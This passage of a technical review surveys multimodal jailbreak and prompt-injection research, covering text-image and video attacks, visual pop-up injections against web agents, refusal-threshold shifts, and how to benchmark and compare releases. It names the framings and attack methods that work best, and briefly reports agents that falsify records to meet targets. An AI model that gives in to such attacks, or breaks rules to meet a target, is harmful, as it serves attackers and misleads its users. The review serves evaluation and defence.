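An attacker can also split a request between text and an image instead of putting all of it in the image. Neither part needs to look harmful, so separate text and image filters may pass both. The problem resembles the earlier example of shuffled captions, in which only the pairings were wrong.

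Kumar and colleagues tested a version of the attack that left a gap in the typed question and put the missing phrase in an image. The attacker needs only ordinary access. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, this worked about as well as splitting the words across several images, so the success rate on the weapons requests also stayed below 25%.

A filter that reacts to the image alone would catch some of these attacks but also block legitimate questions. Li and colleagues tested ten models by pairing harmful images with unrelated harmless questions. Nine of the models refused fewer than 26% of these questions, but Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba, refused 42%, compared with 6% without an image.

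In video, the meaning can also be spread over time. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made videos of one to four short clips showing different scenes related to a harmful request. They tested 1,460 requests on eight models. When they gave the request as text alongside the video, moving from one clip to four raised the attack success rate from 51% to 69% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 55% to 57% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

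Kang and colleagues wrote the request into the picture itself and compared four kinds of input to find out which property of the video mattered. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model | Frames sent as separate images | Still video of the written request | One clip repeated | Different clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.9% | 72.3% | 55.0% | 72.6% |
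| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5% | 64.7% | 44.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33.4% | 40.8% | 28.3% | 49.9% |

All four models were easier to attack with video than with the same frames as separate images. Kang and colleagues also conclude that moving scenes make models more vulnerable than still ones, but the evidence for this is weaker because a still video of the written request worked as well as the clips on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. On Qwen3-VL-8B, one clip succeeded 72% of the time when played once but only about 55% when repeated, so the variety of scenes cannot be the only influence on the success rate.

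Kang and colleagues found that two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, were also easier to attack when given more clips. *SceneJail* (2026) adds that models can respond very differently to the same harmful request depending on the surrounding scene. A safety test that uses only one kind of video may therefore miss failures that occur with other kinds.

As a defence, Kang and colleagues took a random frame from each video and asked the model under attack whether the image was safe. This lowered the average attack success rate from 67% to 17%, and on Qwen3-VL-8B from 73% to less than 1%. However, their comparison of defences covers only harmful videos, so it doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly reject harmless ones.

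Other developers are building filters that examine all the inputs together. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes one for text, images, video and sound. On prompts with images, its average score for recognising harm was 92%, compared with 47% for Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model. Such an average does not show separately how many harmless requests a filter would block. *Omni-UBench* (2026) addresses this by scoring such filters on usefulness as well as safety.

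### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In the attacks described so far, the user is usually the attacker. In prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page, where an agent browsing for an honest user can encounter them. *SnapGuard* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only add content to someone else's site, such as sellers who upload product pictures, from those who own the site and control the whole page.

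*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-ups that looked like ordinary website notices but had buttons leading to a harmful destination not shown on the screen. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a false sign-in page or granted a permission. The tests used harmless copies of websites.

The researchers first tested each defence on 180 fixed pages, with three runs per page. They then let an attacking program rewrite each page in up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. This assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works and can query the protected agent, but has no access to its weights. The table gives the attack success rates against an agent that sees only screenshots.

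| Defence | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of how to resist attacks | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot | 24.3% | 78.3% |

Tests with fixed pages made three of the defences look much stronger than they were. SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, since nearly all of its alarms came from a check of how visually complex the page was. After adaptation, the attacks' average success rate across all ten defences was 92%, but this figure is less useful for judging the effect of adaptation because most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages.

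The pages also worked against agents based on other models. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had adapted them to an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, against which the selected pages succeeded in 98% of runs. Without further changes, the pages succeeded in 92% of runs against an agent based on Gemma 4 and 84% against one based on Muse Glimmer. These models were fairly small, so the rates may not apply to the strongest commercial agents.

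After the researchers retrained WARD-2B on the attack pages, no fixed attack succeeded, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39%. For a second agent, which also reads the page's code, the rate rose from 1% to 77%. The test used the fixed pages, so it does not show whether the retrained detector would resist pages adapted to it. DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the agent that reads code, and in 5 of 60 with the one that sees only screenshots.

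This trade-off arises because a detector that sees only the screen must flag genuine and malicious notices equally often when they look identical. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that operate mobile phone apps. All five were vulnerable, and how realistic the planted content looked did not predict whether it worked. A filter that searches for clumsy fakes would therefore miss many attacks. A more promising check would examine where a button leads or what the agent is about to do.

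### What an image changes inside the model

Even a blank image can change a model's behaviour. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a white rectangle to 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

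They used signal detection theory to separate a model's ability to recognise harm from its general readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones refused. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A lower threshold means that the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's threshold fell from −0.52 to −1.25, and its refusal rate rose from 90.1% to 96.8% for harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% for harmless ones. In an older model, a version of LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate for harmful requests instead fell from 61.8% without the image to 29.3% with it.

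The blank image raised the refusal rate in ten settings, lowered it in seven, and had no clear effect in the other five. Ordinary photographs had a similar effect, but text of the same length did not in most models. The experiment measured whether models refused, not whether their answers were harmful, so some of the newly answered requests may have received useless answers.

The experiments on the models' internal workings suggest that the image takes effect late, at the decision whether to refuse. These models process their input from left to right, so an image placed after a request cannot affect how they process the request. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with the image in that position. Zhang, Feng and colleagues then blocked everything after the image from using information from it. In MiMo-VL-7B, the blank image had lowered refusals of harmful requests from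 94% to 68%, and the block raised them to 96%. In the two LLaVA models, the block reversed only part of the change.

They also measured the average change that the image made to the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model refused 44 of 100 harmless requests without an image and 81 with one. Adding the measured change to the model's internal state raised refusals without an image to 65, and subtracting it lowered refusals with an image to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The measured change accounts for about half of the image's influence on this model, but the researchers cannot explain why images make some models stricter and others looser.

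Li and colleagues searched ten models for individual neurons responsible for refusal. In each model they found between 48 and 130 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total, that helped cause refusals of harmful text. Suppressing them lowered refusals of harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and suppressing those had almost no effect on requests outside the set of images used in the search. The neurons involved in refusing harmful images may therefore be spread more widely through the network, which would make them harder to find. In some models, suppressing the text neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and changed fewer decisions to refuse. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, so the 43-point average does not depend on such phrases.

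Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends primarily on the text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues used harmful requests that models almost always refuse, so an image could hardly raise the refusal rate. In the blank-image study, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests also rose only from 97% to 98%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 50% to 78%. The text can be the main influence while an image still changes the outcome for borderline requests.

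Similar work on sound is at an earlier stage. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) removed a pattern linked to refusal from different parts of several models. Removing it inside the language model made responses less likely to begin with a refusal, but removing it in the projector that connects the language model to the audio encoder did not. The share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from 75% in one model to none in another, so the first word of a response does not reliably predict whether the rest will be harmful.

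Some proposed defences subtract the image's effect from the model's internal state. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They paired jailbreak images with requests that the models refused as plain text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the defence raised the refusal rate from 16% to 62%, while a random change of equal size left it at 16%. They counted these refusals by searching for typical phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, the five models refused between 81% and 95% of the requests even without the defence, and the average gain shrank from 41 percentage points to 8.

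The defence hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images, but Yin and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests it caused the models to refuse. They also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the defence. The correction calculated for one model did not work on another with an internal state of the same size, so an operator would have to recalculate it for each model. If images make a model stricter, subtracting their effect could weaken its refusals, as it did in the experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B.

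## Benchmark comparisons of multimodal models

The laboratory experiments used different requests, models and judges, so their attack success rates are hard to compare. A benchmark gives every model the same tests. Its designers usually work in five steps:

1. Choose areas of harm, such as fraud or violence, and write harmful requests for each.
2. Make matching versions of each request, for example as typed text, a picture and a recording.
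3. Choose the attacks that will disguise the requests.
4. Choose a judge, usually another language model, to label the answers.
5. Turn the labels into a score, such as the attack success rate.

Every step in a benchmark comparison affects the result. For example, a picture or video version of a request may not match the original. For *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) generated a picture and a video for each of 972 harmful requests and had two language models check them. On the first attempt, 19% of the pictures and 27% of the videos failed the check, often because an object was missing or wrong. If the researchers had kept those pictures, a harmless answer would have revealed little about a model's safety.

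### Changing one factor at a time

Most benchmarks pair each request with one wording and one image, so a high attack success rate can't be traced to either one. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests each of 272 harmful requests with every combination of six framings, five kinds of relevant image and two ways of delivering the instructions, for a total of 16,320 tests per model. Every framing appears with the same requests and images, so a difference between two framings' averages must come from the framing.

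They tested 16 models from 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5 graded each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe response) to 5 (detailed harmful guidance), and grades of 4 or 5 counted as successful attacks. The success rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 78% for GLM-4.6V, a Chinese model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9%. The table shows how much the success rate depended on the framing.

| Framing | Average of 16 models | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 |
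|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 64% | 88% | 55% |
| Outline to complete | 60% | 57% | 47% |
| Academic analysis | 57% | 74% | 36% |
| Computer code | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Supposed safety purpose | 32% | 43% | 20% |
| Assigned system role | 23% | 0.1% | 51% |

A benchmark that used only stories would rank InternVL3-8B as far more vulnerable than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and one that used only system roles would reverse the order.

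Wang and colleagues found a gap of 41 percentage points between the best and worst framings, the largest effect of presentation in their study. The gap between areas of harm was smaller, with averages ranging from 27% for sexual content to 57% for cyber abuse. In 14 of the 16 models, results varied even more between individual requests than between framings, partly because the extremes of 272 requests with 60 answers each naturally lie further apart than the extremes of six framings with 2,720 answers each.

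Images had a smaller effect. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time without an image, 35% to 37% with a blank, noisy or nature image as a control, and 43% to 48% with an image related to the request. The content of the image seems to matter more than its presence. A small average effect for blank images can still hide opposite effects in different models, as in the earlier experiments with white rectangles.

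Wang and colleagues also conclude that images suggesting authority are especially effective. In the control comparison, authorization documents raised the success rate to 48% and images of danger raised it to 43%. But their results for all 16 models average 47% and 45%, and the documents were more effective than the danger images in only nine models. The evidence that relevant images raise the success rate is stronger than the evidence that suggesting authority raises it further.

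To look for a cause, the researchers compared how the two kinds of image affected the internal states of Gemma 3 12B, one of the models on which documents were more effective. The states differed most in the later layers, where the documents also drew attention away from the words describing the harm. The researchers did not alter these states, so they found an association but did not demonstrate a cause.

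Attacks succeeded less often on average when the instructions were drawn as an image (41%) than when they were typed (51%). Models misread or misunderstood 4.1% of the drawn instructions and 0.4% of the typed ones. Excluding those cases narrows the gap only from 10 points to 8.5, so these errors explain little of it. The gap ranged from less than one point in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50 points in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

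This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who found that pictures of text were much more effective than typed text for weapons requests. The results may differ because their typed requests were undisguised, and models usually refused them. In *MMJailBench*, the typed requests already had a jailbreak framing, so the picture could add less.

### Attacks, defences and the meaning of success

*MMJailBench* explains where a model is weak but includes few published attacks. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for 13 attacks and 15 defences, with requests from nine areas of harm phrased as questions, commands or statements. Each answer is scored for harmfulness (1 to 10), how well it follows the request (1 to 5) and its level of detail (1 to 5). An attack succeeds only if all three scores are at least 3, so a dangerous but vague answer counts as a failed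 attack.

This rule lowers the success rate of models that cannot give detailed answers. In tests on MiniGPT-4, an older model, the average detail score was below 3 for all five attacks that used the model's weights. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the missing detail could reflect either caution or lack of ability.

The next table compares three attacks that need no access to the model's weights. FigStep puts the request in an image as text, MML encodes the request so that the model has to decode it, and CS-DJ surrounds the request with distracting pictures.

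| Model | FigStep | MML | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4% | 15% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 57% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 51% | 32% |
| GLM-4.1V | 51% | 23% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 45% | 0.3% | 26% |

DeepSeek-VL2 looks like one of the least safe models on FigStep but the safest on MML, probably because it failed to decode the MML requests. Its answers to MML scored 1.19 out of 5 for following the request, well below the 2.27 of Claude Sonnet 4, even though Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of these attacks. A future version of DeepSeek-VL2 that decodes such requests better could be more vulnerable without any change to its safety training.

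How well a defence worked also depended on the attack. On GPT-4o, the filter QGuard cut the success rate of the MML attack from 57% to 0.1%, but that of the CS-DJ attack only from 23% to 19%. JailGuard, which checks whether altered copies of an input produce different answers, cut CS-DJ's success rate to 3% but left MML's at 56%. Jia and colleagues compared defences only by attack success rate, so a filter that blocked every request would have received a perfect score.

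Some of their written conclusions also disagree with their data. They say the filter ShieldLM holds attacks to about 8% to 21%, but their results for MML show 56%. They also give two different answers about which phrasing of a request is most effective.

### Sound, video and combined inputs

Feng and colleagues divide audio benchmarks into those that use existing text jailbreaks read aloud and those that alter the voice or the signal. *JALMBench* (2025) includes both and covers 12 models, with 245,355 recordings that vary in language, accent and voice. *The Alignment Curse* found that, on five models that accept both text and audio, text jailbreaks succeeded more often on average than attacks designed for audio. Testing such a model only with recordings could therefore miss the easiest way to attack it.

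For video, the main difficulty is separating the effect of the video from the effect of the question. *V-DEAL* (2026) compares harmful and harmless questions, each with and without a harmful video. If a model answers a harmless question safely without the video but gives harmful help with it, the video must have contributed. *V-DEAL* also separates refusals from other safe answers, because a model can avoid giving harmful help without refusing.

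Pan and colleagues tested combined inputs by turning each of 972 requests into 24 versions, or 23,328 tests in total. All 11 models had lower safety scores when text accompanied a picture, video or recording than when they received one kind of input, and their scores were lower still when text, sound and pictures were combined. The attack success rate for MiniCPM-o 2.6 rose from 18% with one kind of input to 47% with two and 60% with three, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 7% to 9% and 11%.

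These rates are a better basis for comparison than the overall safety scores, which also reward refusals. Applying the researchers' formula to the rates for Gemini 3 Pro with three kinds of input gives a score of about 0.64, but the published score is 0.75.

*Omni-UBench*, which tested 15 models as filters, found the opposite pattern. On average, the models recognised 42% of harmful requests in video alone, 76% when text accompanied the video and 93% when there was also sound. In many of these tests, each input repeats the same harmful request, which gives a filter several chances to notice it. When a text and an image were each harmless alone but harmful together, the average was 39%. Results on combined inputs can therefore differ greatly depending on whether each input repeats the harm or the harm comes only from the combination.

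A benchmark can't identify filters that flag too much unless it includes harmless examples. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had a fairly high safety score in *Omni-UBench*, but it flagged nearly every blank image, silent recording and meaningless text. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none of these, but it flagged 37% of ordinary images and 59% of ordinary videos when they came with wording typical of jailbreaks.

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and unsafe scenes that differ in only one or two details of the image, sound or speech. The best models classified about 64% of scenes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. OmniVinci recognised 93% of the unsafe scenes involving property damage, more than any other model, but only 17% of the safe ones. A benchmark without safe scenes would have ranked it first in that category. Replacing the images with written descriptions made the models tested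 this way more accurate, so some of their errors came from misreading the image rather than misjudging the danger.

### Misunderstood requests and mistaken judges

A model that does not understand a request can look safe. Suppose a model understands half of the spoken requests and gives harmful answers to 40% of those. Its attack success rate over all requests is 20%, the same as if it understood every request and gave harmful answers to 20% of them.

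Pan and colleagues therefore first ask each model to describe the input, and count only the inputs it understood:

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also checks understanding before judging safety. The unconditional rate, measured over all inputs, describes what an attacker can achieve today, while the conditional rate, measured only over inputs the model understood, better indicates what might happen if the model understood audio better. Conditional rates are harder to compare between models because each model is judged on different inputs, and a weaker model may understand only the simplest ones.

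The judge adds errors of its own. If p is the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 90% and f = 10%, a model that gives harmful answers 50% of the time has a measured rate of 50%, but a model that gives them 2% of the time has a measured rate of 11.6%. The judge's false alarms therefore matter most for the safest models, because almost all of their answers are harmless. Researchers who know s and f can solve the equation for p, as in the earlier pneumonia example, but only if the judge has the same error rates on every model's answers.

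Pan and colleagues judged answers by a majority vote of five language models, and people reviewed votes that split three to two. On a sample of 500 answers, the vote agreed with a human majority 90% of the time about harmfulness and 94% about understanding. The researchers examined 39 disagreements about harm and attributed only five to clear errors by the models. Most of the others involved borderline severity or cultural differences, so a different group of people might also have disagreed with the human majority.

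GPT-5's grades in *MMJailBench* agreed closely with those of human experts, and the two gave success rates only 0.3 points apart. However, GPT-5 also had the lowest success rate of the models tested. The overall agreement does not rule out that GPT-5 graded its own answers leniently, because those answers are only one-sixteenth of the total. Human graders or another company's model could check this by regrading a sample of them.

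### The number of tests needed

Text, images, sound and video give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of one or more input types. With 10 areas of harm and five languages, a tester has 15 × 10 × 5 = 750 combinations to cover.

Even a cell without failures needs many tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

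p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is about 1%. Running 300 tests in each of the 750 cells takes 225,000 tests, and each bound has a 5% chance of being too low. Keeping the chance that any of the 750 bounds is too low below 5% takes about 957 tests per cell, or roughly 718,000 in total. Repeating the 300 tests per cell for each of the six framings from *MMJailBench* would raise the total from 225,000 to 1.35 million.

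Testing fewer cells or relying on an average can hide a complete failure in one cell. A model that fails every test in one of the 750 cells and none elsewhere has an average failure rate of 0.13%. If a tester spreads 300 tests over the cells at random, there is a 67% chance that none of them lands in the failing cell.

Existing benchmarks cover only part of this space. Pan and colleagues include nine of the 15 input combinations, with 204 requests about illegal activity but only 54 about malware. Even a perfect result on one version of the malware requests would leave an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. Wang and colleagues offer a shorter version of their benchmark with 1,500 tests, whose results differed from the full version by 0.8 points on average. The shorter version can estimate a model's overall rate with less testing, but it has fewer than three tests for each combination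 of harm area, framing, image type and delivery.

Large test counts can also overstate the evidence because many tests repeat the same request. The recordings in *JALMBench* come from only 246 distinct harmful requests. If each request has m versions and the results for two versions have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of tests = total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Each request in *MMJailBench* has 60 versions. If the correlation between results for versions of the same request were 0.2, the 16,320 tests would provide about as much information on the average failure rate as 1,275 independent tests.

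A tester with a limited budget could begin with 60 tests per cell, or 45,000 in all. A cell with a 5% failure rate would then have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The tester could use the remaining tests on cells that produced failures, cells that are heavily used, or cells where a failure could do the most serious harm.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who studies the model can search for attacks the benchmark does not contain, as the adapted web pages in the earlier experiments showed.

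OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both kinds of test. The fixed set contains jailbreaks that other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra resisted more of these jailbreaks than its predecessors, but OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores were expected because the attacks were designed against them. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

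In the adaptive test, attackers read each answer and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts, which is a much harder standard than average resistance per attempt. For example, OpenAI reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still have a 19% chance of at least one success, down from 98%.

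OpenAI tested images separately, using disallowed requests that combined images and text. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak tests does not mention images or sound, so the improvement against adaptive attackers may not extend to those inputs. The tests also left out the classifiers that protect the public service, which would make it harder for attacks to succeed.

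Another problem with public benchmarks is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Pan and colleagues took all 972 of their requests from five existing public collections, and *Omni-UBench* draws on 37. A model trained on the requests may recognise them without having learned to recognise the same harm in a new form.

*Omni-UBench* trained MiniCPM-o 4.5 as a filter on part of its collection and tested it on different examples. Training raised the share of MML attacks that the filter recognised from 0% to 94%. When the harm came only from combining a harmless text with a harmless image, the share rose only from 12% to 17%. After training, the filter also began to flag 96% of silent recordings as unsafe.

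## The same safety tests repeated on successive releases

A benchmark result describes one release, and providers often replace a release within months. Testing the successor with the same prompts can show whether it is safer. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers publish such comparisons, for example between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. These comparisons test whether a known change made the model more or less harmful, while the monitors are meant to detect unannounced changes within one release.

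### Two generations of multimodal models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) compared four multimodal models with their successors. The researchers work at Appen, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only equivalents that used the same attack strategy. In one pair, the user wanted a singer's home address and attached her photograph in one prompt and gave her name in the other.

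Each model answered each prompt once. Annotators rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had produced it. Seventeen annotators gave 47,408 ratings to the first generation of models, and twelve gave 34,848 to the second.

The published attack success rates closely match the share of ratings that are 2 or higher. A rating of 2 means "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. The table gives the appendix's rates for each kind of prompt. Its last two columns use the published rating counts to compare this threshold with a stricter one.

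| Models | Image and text | Text only | All prompts, rated 2 or higher | All prompts, rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% |

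### Conflicting figures in the Appen study

The main text of the study gives different rates for the first generation. GPT-4o's rates are 6.7% for prompts with images and 4.3% for text alone, while GPT-5's are 27.4% and 26.2%. On these figures both rates rose, but the main text also reports a fall of 4 percentage points for text-only prompts. It describes text as the more effective input in the first generation, although the rates it quotes for GPT-4o, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus are all higher with images.

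The appendix is more credible. Its rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 produce the reported changes, a rise of 18 points with images and a fall of 4 points without them. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier paper on the first generation, gives overall rates of 19% for GPT-4o, 11% for Claude, 62% for Pixtral and 39% for Qwen. These agree with the counts of ratings. Rates of 6.7% and 4.3% could not average to GPT-4o's overall rate of 19%.

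According to the appendix, text prompts were more effective against three of the four older models. Qwen VL Plus was the exception, so the later paper's claim that this held for every model is wrong. Among the newer models, the two kinds of prompt worked about equally well except on Pixtral Large, where text still had a 10-point advantage.

In both generations, Pixtral models received harmful ratings most often and Claude models least often, whether or not "mildly harmful" ratings are counted. The conclusion that GPT-5 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o depends on counting them. The share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14%, while the share of more serious ones fell from 15% to 13%. Someone worried about serious harm could conclude that GPT-5 was slightly safer. The counts do not separate prompts with images from text-only prompts, so they do not show how serious the 18-point rise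 with images was.

Ford and colleagues also attribute the Claude models' low rates to frequent refusals, but their data contradict this. Standard refusals made up 13% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. In the second generation, the shares were 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for Qwen Omni. Over three-quarters of the ratings for each Claude model were for harmless answers that were not standard refusals.

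### The mixed model

A simple average does not take into account that some prompts are more provocative and some annotators stricter. Ford and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model, which estimates these influences together. In simplified form, for each point k on the scale,

log-odds(rating above k) = model + input type + interaction + prompt + annotator − cₖ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, and cₖ is the cut-off for point k. The interaction lets images affect each model differently. The equation omits small terms for the annotators' age and gender.

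The estimates are consistent with the success rates in the appendix. The odds of a higher rating were about four times as large for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o on prompts with images, and about half as large on text-only prompts.

The narrow error margins understate the uncertainty in these estimates. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation did not fully converge. Their statistical model, as described, also has no term for the individual answer, so it treats the 12 to 16 ratings of one answer as largely separate evidence about the AI model. If GPT-5 happened to give an unusually bad answer, all twelve annotators would have rated it.

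A table that should compare the harmfulness of each pair of models appears to contain the wrong results. The differences it lists match those between the models' separately estimated refusal rates, so the table is not evidence about harm.

### How much a rate can change by chance

Another set of 363 prompts would have produced somewhat different rates. If each prompt gives one yes-or-no result, a success rate p measured on n prompts has a 95% margin of error of

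1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.25 and n = 363, the margin is about 4.5 percentage points. If two releases have similar rates and are treated as separate samples, the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 6.3 points.

In the Appen study, the changes for prompts with images range from 11 to 18 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain them. For text-only prompts, the changes of 2 to 4 points in the GPT, Pixtral and Qwen families are within the margin, but Claude's rise of 8 points is outside it.

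A study can also easily miss a change only slightly larger than its margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points in this example. For Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. A provider that reported "no significant change" from such a short test could have missed a large one.

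### Pairing the same prompts

Because both releases answer the same prompts, a tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the new release fails, and c the share on which only the old one does. The rate changes by b − c, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Only prompts that one release fails and the other passes count toward b and c. Suppose each release fails on 25% of 363 prompts. If their failures are unrelated, b and c are each about 19% of prompts, and the margin is 6.3 points, as before. If they mostly fail on the same prompts, so that b and c are each 5%, the margin falls to about 3.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 5 points, a tester would need roughly 1,180 prompts in the first case and 310 in the second.

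*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with their predecessors. Each agent was given 40 office and laboratory scenarios in which breaking a rule, for example by falsifying patient records, would help meet a target. The share of runs with serious violations rose in four model families and fell in five, but in a paired analysis only two changes were clearly larger than chance. The rate rose from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. With only 40 scenarios, even a fall of 12 percentage points between two versions of Gemini Pro could have been chance.

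Pairing does not remove the randomness in a model's answers, but a tester can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that testers can detect differences several times smaller by combining pairing with averaging. Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between them must be noise, so testers can use it to judge how large a difference between releases should be before they treat it as real. Ford and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not run this check.

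### What changes when the annotators change

Pairing also cannot correct for a new group of annotators. The refusal analysis in the Appen study includes 29 participants, the sum of the groups of 17 and 12, so the two groups apparently shared no members. Suppose that 25% of each release's answers are harmful and that both groups recognise 90% of them. If the first group wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful and the second marks 12%, the measured rate rises from 26% to 32% even though the releases are equally harmful.

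This problem is especially relevant to the GPT result. Across all models, annotators disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, and the success threshold lies between those two ratings. Pairs of annotators gave GPT-4o's answers the same rating 79% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-5. A second group of annotators who used "mildly harmful" more freely could have produced part of the rise.

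The mixed model indicates how much uncertainty the change adds. Annotators' strictness varied with a standard deviation of 0.60 on the log-odds scale, so the difference between the average strictness of two random groups has a standard error of about

0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) ≈ 0.23

Differences between annotators account for nearly all of the 0.24 standard error in the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5, because no one rated both generations. Comparisons of GPT-4o with the other first-generation models, which the same people rated, have standard errors of only 0.06 or 0.07. Adding prompts would barely reduce the larger error. Reducing it substantially would take more annotators, or some who rated both generations.

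The rates for GPT and Claude rose, while those for Pixtral and Qwen fell. A uniformly stricter second group would have raised every model's rate, so strictness alone cannot explain the whole pattern. The finding that the gap between GPT and Pixtral narrowed from 43 points to 28 is therefore more reliable than the size of either family's change.

The best remedy is to mix stored answers from the old release with answers from the new one and have the same people rate both without knowing which is which. Kaplan argues that a constant judge's biases cancel out. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the biases cancel only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on both systems. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each measures rates of 46% and 60%. If one release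 refuses bluntly and the next gives long, cautious answers, the same judge may find one kind of answer harder to classify.

### Four generations of Gemma

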